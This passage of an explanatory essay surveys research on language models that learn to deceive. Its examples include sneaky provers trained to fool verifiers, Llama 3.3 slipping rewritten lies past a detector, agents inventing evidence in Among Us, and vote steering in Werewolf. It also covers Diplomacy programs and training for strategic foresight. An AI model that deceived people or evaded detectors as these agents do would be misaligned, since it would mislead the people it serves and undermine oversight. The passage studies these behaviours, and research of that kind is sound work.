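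Every verifier got the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of training, so only the mixture of solutions changed between rounds. Comparing the first verifier with later ones therefore comes close to testing what happens when the adapting liar is removed.

Kirchner and colleagues trained new cheats against each verifier. Cheats got past the first version of a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation, but none got past a later version within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the computation took longer to become robust, and two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the last rounds. In this experiment, training against a liar who adapts produced a better detector. Some of the gain could have come from more varied data, because the later data also included the helpful prover's solutions.

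Training became unstable when the verifier was far too small relative to the prover. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

As training against the verifier went on, human judges with 45 seconds per solution got better at checking the helpful prover's work and worse at checking the sneaky prover's, though the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to narrow this gap by having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into something easy to check.

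A verifier doesn't always have to learn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes systems in which a fixed program, written by people, questions a trained model (the prover) about each answer. The program's design must ensure that it rejects false answers from any prover, including ones nobody has built yet. This is an extreme case of costly signalling, because a liar has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes. But the method works only for questions whose answers people know how to check formally, which excludes most of what people lie about.

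### Lying without game training

A developer who wants a good detector may not want to train a good liar, but avoiding competitive training won't prevent a model from lying. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 got about 90% of its rewritten lies past the detector using only instructions and feedback. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026), a detector built on GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate at identifying the mafia in 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents than in 28 games between people. That isn't conclusive evidence that GPT-4o lies better than people, because its innocent players may also have been harder to tell apart from its guilty ones. In the Among Us experiment, impostors that nobody had trained to deceive sometimes copied the way crewmates talk.

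Models trained on human text have been exposed to many lies, so these results aren't surprising. Models can also pick up lying in roles other than the deceiver's. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates were rewarded for persuading one another of the truth, but they sometimes invented evidence to get the real impostor ejected.

Competition can still make a model a better liar. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, self-play raised the wolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Withholding competitive training may therefore keep a model from improving at deception, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be unable to deceive. Training only the detecting side, as Zhang and colleagues did with their villagers, avoids rewarding a model for lying. It can still teach persuasion, because those villagers also learned to steer other players' votes. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for steering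 votes away from a hidden wolf, and the wolves' win rate rose with all five models tested.

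## Can strategic foresight be learned without rivals?

Deceiving people takes foresight. A spy in Avalon may let an early mission succeed so that the other players will trust them later. Honest players also have to anticipate how both rivals and allies will respond over several steps, so a rival may not be the only useful training partner.

### How many steps ahead?

In one guessing game, each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. People who guess at random average 50. Someone who expects this should guess 33, someone who expects everybody else to guess 33 should guess 22, and so on:

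guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

Levels 0 to 3 give guesses of 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. Repeating the step forever leads to 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Zero is a poor guess against ordinary people because most of them stop after a few steps of reasoning. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* lists the targets from several real contests. The target was 24.49 in the first round of the experiment behind Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) and 12.61 in a 1997 newspaper contest, where readers had more time to think. The table shows how far each guess would have been from those targets.

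| Guess | Distance from 24.49 | Distance from 12.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.5 | 37.4 |
| 33.3 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| 22.2 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 14.8 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 24.5 | 12.6 |

When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the best player reasons about one step ahead of the others. Self-play wouldn't teach a program how many steps ahead to reason, because a copy can always win by guessing lower than the rest, and the guesses would drift towards 0. Records of earlier contests would teach it, without playing at all, to guess about 24 in a laboratory contest.

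However, records go out of date when people learn. Nagel's *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* reports that guesses approach the equilibrium when the same group plays several rounds. If everybody guessed the previous round's target, a target of 24.5 would be followed by 16.3 and then 10.9, and a program that kept guessing 24 would miss by more each round.

The number of players also matters, because with only two, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 0 and 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, so 0 is closer. A player who guesses 0 therefore can't lose to a single opponent, even though the same guess usually loses in a larger group.

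### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy shows a similar change on a much larger scale. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two players' orders match exactly, so players need allies, although only one can win outright. In a draw, researchers usually score each player by the square of the number of centres held, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average 14.3%.

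Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. It plays the version without messages. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders on a turn, so DORA works with a small selection:

1. A network proposes plausible orders for every player.
2. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time, and keeps changes that do better.
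3. It computes an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, using a second network to judge the resulting positions.
4. It plays its part of that equilibrium, and both networks learn from the results.

DORA played top human players in 26 games of a two-player version, France against Austria. The humans could practise against it first. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck.

Bakhtin and colleagues had one program play against six copies of another in Diplomacy, a seven-player game. SearchBot, an earlier program, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

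| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Self-play program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The third row rules out the idea that DORA is simply a weak player, since DORA does badly there even among DORA agents from a different run. Each run seems to settle on its own equilibrium, much as Hanabi agents settle on private codes. For example, two allies may both benefit from attacking a third player, but they must agree on who attacks and who supports. If a group always assigns these roles one way and a newcomer expects the other, the newcomer's orders fail.

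In a two-player zero-sum game, there is no ally to coordinate with, and an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA had plenty of rivals in training, but it learned from them to anticipate players like itself.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

Records of human games show what people tend to do, but an agent trained on them can still drift away from human play during self-play. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. Later researchers noted that self-play made the network stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

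Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added an anchor. Their program, Diplodocus, values a strategy by its expected score minus a penalty for differing from human play:

value = expected score − λ × (distance from imitated human play)

The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. If Q(a) is the expected score of action a and τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose it, then, leaving out a term that shrinks as the calculation proceeds, the method chooses a with probability proportional to:

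τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B earns 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the method picks B about 11% of the time, which is close to human play. It picks B 23% of the time with λ = 0.1 and almost always with λ = 0.01.

Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, so some stick closely to human habits and others look harder for good moves. It uses a low λ for its own move, so it can play better than the roughly human players in its model.

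To test this, Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six humans, and each of four programs played 50 games. The researchers also tested a larger set of programs in a mixed pool of AI players.

| Program | How it learned | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |
| HedgeBot | Human games, plus looking one turn ahead | 14% | – |
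| DNVI | Self-play that started from human play | 15% | – |
| BRBot | Practice against imitated humans | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play, with a looser anchor for some players | 29% | 26% |

Among players with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by rating, and DORA came 32nd out of 43. Three expert players, who didn't know which program was which, all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

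Self-play without an anchor added almost nothing to what programs gained from human data, with HedgeBot scoring 14% and DNVI 15%. Anchored self-play roughly doubled those scores. The anchor also kept predictions of human moves accurate, while unanchored programs predicted them less accurately as training went on.

BRBot is the most useful comparison here because its six training opponents copied human play and never adapted to BRBot. It still scored 23% in games with people, well above an equal share of one seventh. Diplodocus trained with players who also planned, and it scored three or four points more. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so this gap could be chance. In games among programs, the gap was about ten points with standard errors of one point, so training with players who plan clearly helped there.

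Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot learned to exploit blunders that models imitating humans make more often than real people do. If so, better records of human play might close some of the gap without any rival. But BRBot doesn't show that foresight can arise without competition, because the people in the records were trying to beat one another.

### Adding conversation

Most people play Diplomacy with private messages between turns. Cicero was the first program to play this version at human level, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in 2022. It uses anchored self-play to learn how to judge positions, but simulating conversations during self-play would have cost too much, so its language comes from 40,408 human games with messages. On each turn:

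1. A network trained on human games predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner adjusts the predictions, because players are more likely to do what benefits them.
3. Cicero chooses a good response, with a weak anchor to what a human would do.
4. A language model writes messages that fit the planned moves, and filters remove those that are nonsensical or would give away too much.

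In one example, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England's fleet will withdraw and moves its own forces away. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and defends the coast. If England agrees on condition that Cicero gives up two positions, Cicero keeps its armies there because leaving would make it too vulnerable. So Cicero can respond to a possible trick by checking what the other player would gain from breaking the promise, without a separate lie detector.

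Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, where its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. But its planning only considers how messages affect the current turn. It doesn't account for whether breaking a promise now will lose it an ally later, which is an important part of foresight in Diplomacy.

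Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's messages improved its results. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The best kind of communication added only 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

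Cicero also won 20 of 24 games played with people, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. When humans suggested a move that another human hadn't planned, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. This suggests that predicting what people will do is easier to learn from records than persuading them.

### Novelty or opposition?

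Diplomacy combines rivalry with constantly changing situations, so it can't show which one makes understanding other players worthwhile. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Monte, Robalino and Robson, 2012) separates the two in a mathematical model.

When one group of vervet monkeys is losing a fight with another, a member sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident in a losing fight and learned to repeat it. Only a monkey that understands the fear would have a reason to try the call in a new situation.

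In the simplest version of the model, player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes. At first, player 1 doesn't know which outcomes player 2 prefers. One type of player 1 learns each game separately by playing it. The other type learns player 2's preferences and can use that knowledge in any game with the same outcomes.

New outcomes keep appearing. With n outcomes, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to learn about but n⁴ possible games, because each game has four endings. Suppose the nth outcome arrives after about n^α rounds, so a higher α means new outcomes appear more slowly. The table uses α = 3.

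| Outcomes so far | Pairs of outcomes | Possible games | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1 trillion | 1 billion |

By the last row, someone who learns each game separately has seen at most 0.1% of the possible games, but there has been enough time to see player 2 choose between nearly every pair. Monte and colleagues prove that when α is between 2 and 4, the share of preferences that player 1 can learn approaches 100% while the share of familiar games approaches zero. Below 2, change is too fast for either type to learn, and above 4 it is slow enough for both.

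In longer games, the lower limit stays at 2 but the upper limit rises to the number of endings. A game with three stages and two choices at each has eight endings, so understanding the other players helps over a wider range.

The proof does not depend on the players being rivals. Their preferences may conflict or agree, and each player belongs to a population so large that nobody gains by hiding a preference. Novelty alone is therefore enough to make it worthwhile to learn what others want.

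The result depends partly on how limited the other type of player is. Monte and colleagues point out that a player who remembered what player 2 did in each part of a game, without thinking about preferences, would do equally well in the two-stage version. The advantage there comes from reusing knowledge, which doesn't require a theory of mind. In longer games, that player would still fall behind.

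In an older explanation, opposition plays the main role. If animals gain by deceiving one another, evolution favours those that can see through the deception, and then better deceivers. Nitay Alon, a researcher interviewed in AIhub's *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), takes a similar view of deception, as Wagner and colleagues do of competition. This explanation is compatible with the one based on novelty if novelty rewards learning what others want, and opposition also rewards working out what they think about you.

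### Language models in strategic games

Language models get plenty of novelty from training on records of an enormous range of situations, but they don't always use what they know. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, now an old model, play simple games over several rounds. It did well in games where looking after its own interests was enough, but in the prisoner's dilemma it kept betraying a partner who had betrayed it once.

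GPT-4, like Mixtral, did badly in the battle of the sexes, a game in which people often take turns getting their favourite option. GPT-4 could predict that a partner was alternating, but kept choosing its own favourite. It played better, including with people, when it was asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This took no extra training, so part of the problem was that GPT-4 didn't apply the foresight it already had.

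Public contests compare newer models but give little evidence of how they learned. In August 2025, Google and its data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4, both now outdated, four games to none in the final of the first chess tournament. Winning such a contest shows only that a model plays better than its competitors, which may not be strong players.

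### Training a model to expect a reaction

Ordinary self-play adjusts each player as if the other were going to stay the same. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add a term for the other player's reaction. In simplified form, each update is:

change = (step that improves own result) − (penalty for drifting from the earlier model) + η × (effect of the other player's behaviour on own result) × (effect of own behaviour on the other player's learning)

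The number η sets how much the reaction counts. If η is zero, the method is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues trained models on a cooperative game and a competitive one. In the cooperative game, a speaker names one feature of an object per turn until a listener identifies the object, and they share a higher reward if they use fewer turns. Both do better if the speaker anticipates how the listener will interpret each feature. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word first.

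Each model first imitated example dialogues, then learned from recorded games between two copies of itself. The table gives average scores on seven other strategic games, none of which the models had trained on. (The scores for untrained models are recalculated from the seven results, because the printed averages don't match them.)

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
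| Cooperative game, imitation only | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Cooperative game, ordinary self-play | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Cooperative game, with foresight term | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Competitive game, imitation only | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Competitive game, ordinary self-play | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| Competitive game, with foresight term | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Both games, ordinary self-play | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Both games, with foresight term | 60.1 | 64.3 |

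The foresight term beat ordinary self-play in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Models trained on the cooperative game did as well as those trained on the competitive one, even though the competitive game supplied about twice as many dialogues to imitate and three times as many starting points for self-play. This suggests that learning foresight does not require a rival.

These differences are small, and each score averages repeated tests rather than repeated training runs. The two games also differ in more than their rewards. As with the SPIRAL and MARSHAL experiments, a stronger test would use one game and change only whether the players share a score. The result still suggests that practice with another player who reacts can improve foresight, whether that player is a partner or an opponent.

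### Forecasting without a rival

A model can also learn foresight by predicting real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. The model read news headlines, gave a probability, and received a reward based on what happened. It became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model from late 2024, and its probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened.

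The usual penalty for a forecast is the squared error. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.8, its penalty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. This penalty doesn't require an opponent who gains from the model's mistakes. Many of the events on prediction markets depend on what voters, judges or governments decide, so a model trained to forecast them learns to anticipate people.

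A forecasting model learns only part of strategic foresight. A negotiator has to choose an offer, and that offer changes what the other side does next. A forecaster doesn't choose a move, and its prediction of a court's ruling doesn't normally change the ruling.

### When deeper modelling backfires

The player who guesses 0 in the two-thirds game loses by assuming that everyone else reasons without limit. Alon argues that the same kind of mistake can make people or programs paranoid. In his research, reasoning deeply about others' intentions helped in deceptive settings but did harm in friendly ones, because it led to suspicion of people with no hidden motive.

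Suppose a stranger offers a deal that gains you 10 if the stranger is honest and loses you 10 otherwise. Accepting earns an average of 8 in a town where 90% of strangers are honest, and loses an average of 8 in a town where only 10% are. Someone who has learned to refuse every offer in the second town avoids an average loss of 8 per deal there, but gives up an average gain of 8 per deal after moving to the first.

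Training only against rivals could therefore teach a system to expect hostility where there is none. Alon's remedy is to notice when predictions about someone keep failing, then stop modelling that person and fall back on a simple rule. This limits the damage from both gullibility and suspicion. Knowing when to reason about other minds is thus part of the skill, and practice in a single kind of setting is unlikely to teach it.

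### An opponent who has studied you

Records can teach a system what people usually do, as BRBot and the forecasting model show. They are less reliable once people change their behaviour because of the system. Cicero's league opponents weren't told that they were playing a program. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, the players knew that programs were taking part and could often identify them. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Cicero had learned from games between people, so its records understated how often people would lie to it.

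Cicero still won most of those games. A system is more vulnerable when an opponent can study it at length. As in Go, this is true even of systems that play far better than people. Bakhtin and colleagues froze the two-player version of DORA, which had beaten top humans, and trained other programs to exploit it. The best of these won 90.5% of games against DORA, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

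Computing an equilibrium can protect a system from being exploited in small two-player games, but not in a seven-player game where it needs allies. There it has to anticipate players who are also anticipating it, including some who are looking for its weaknesses. Diplodocus did well in its tournament, but that doesn't show that it can do this, because the players were anonymous and nobody could recognise it from one game to the next and return with a plan to beat it.
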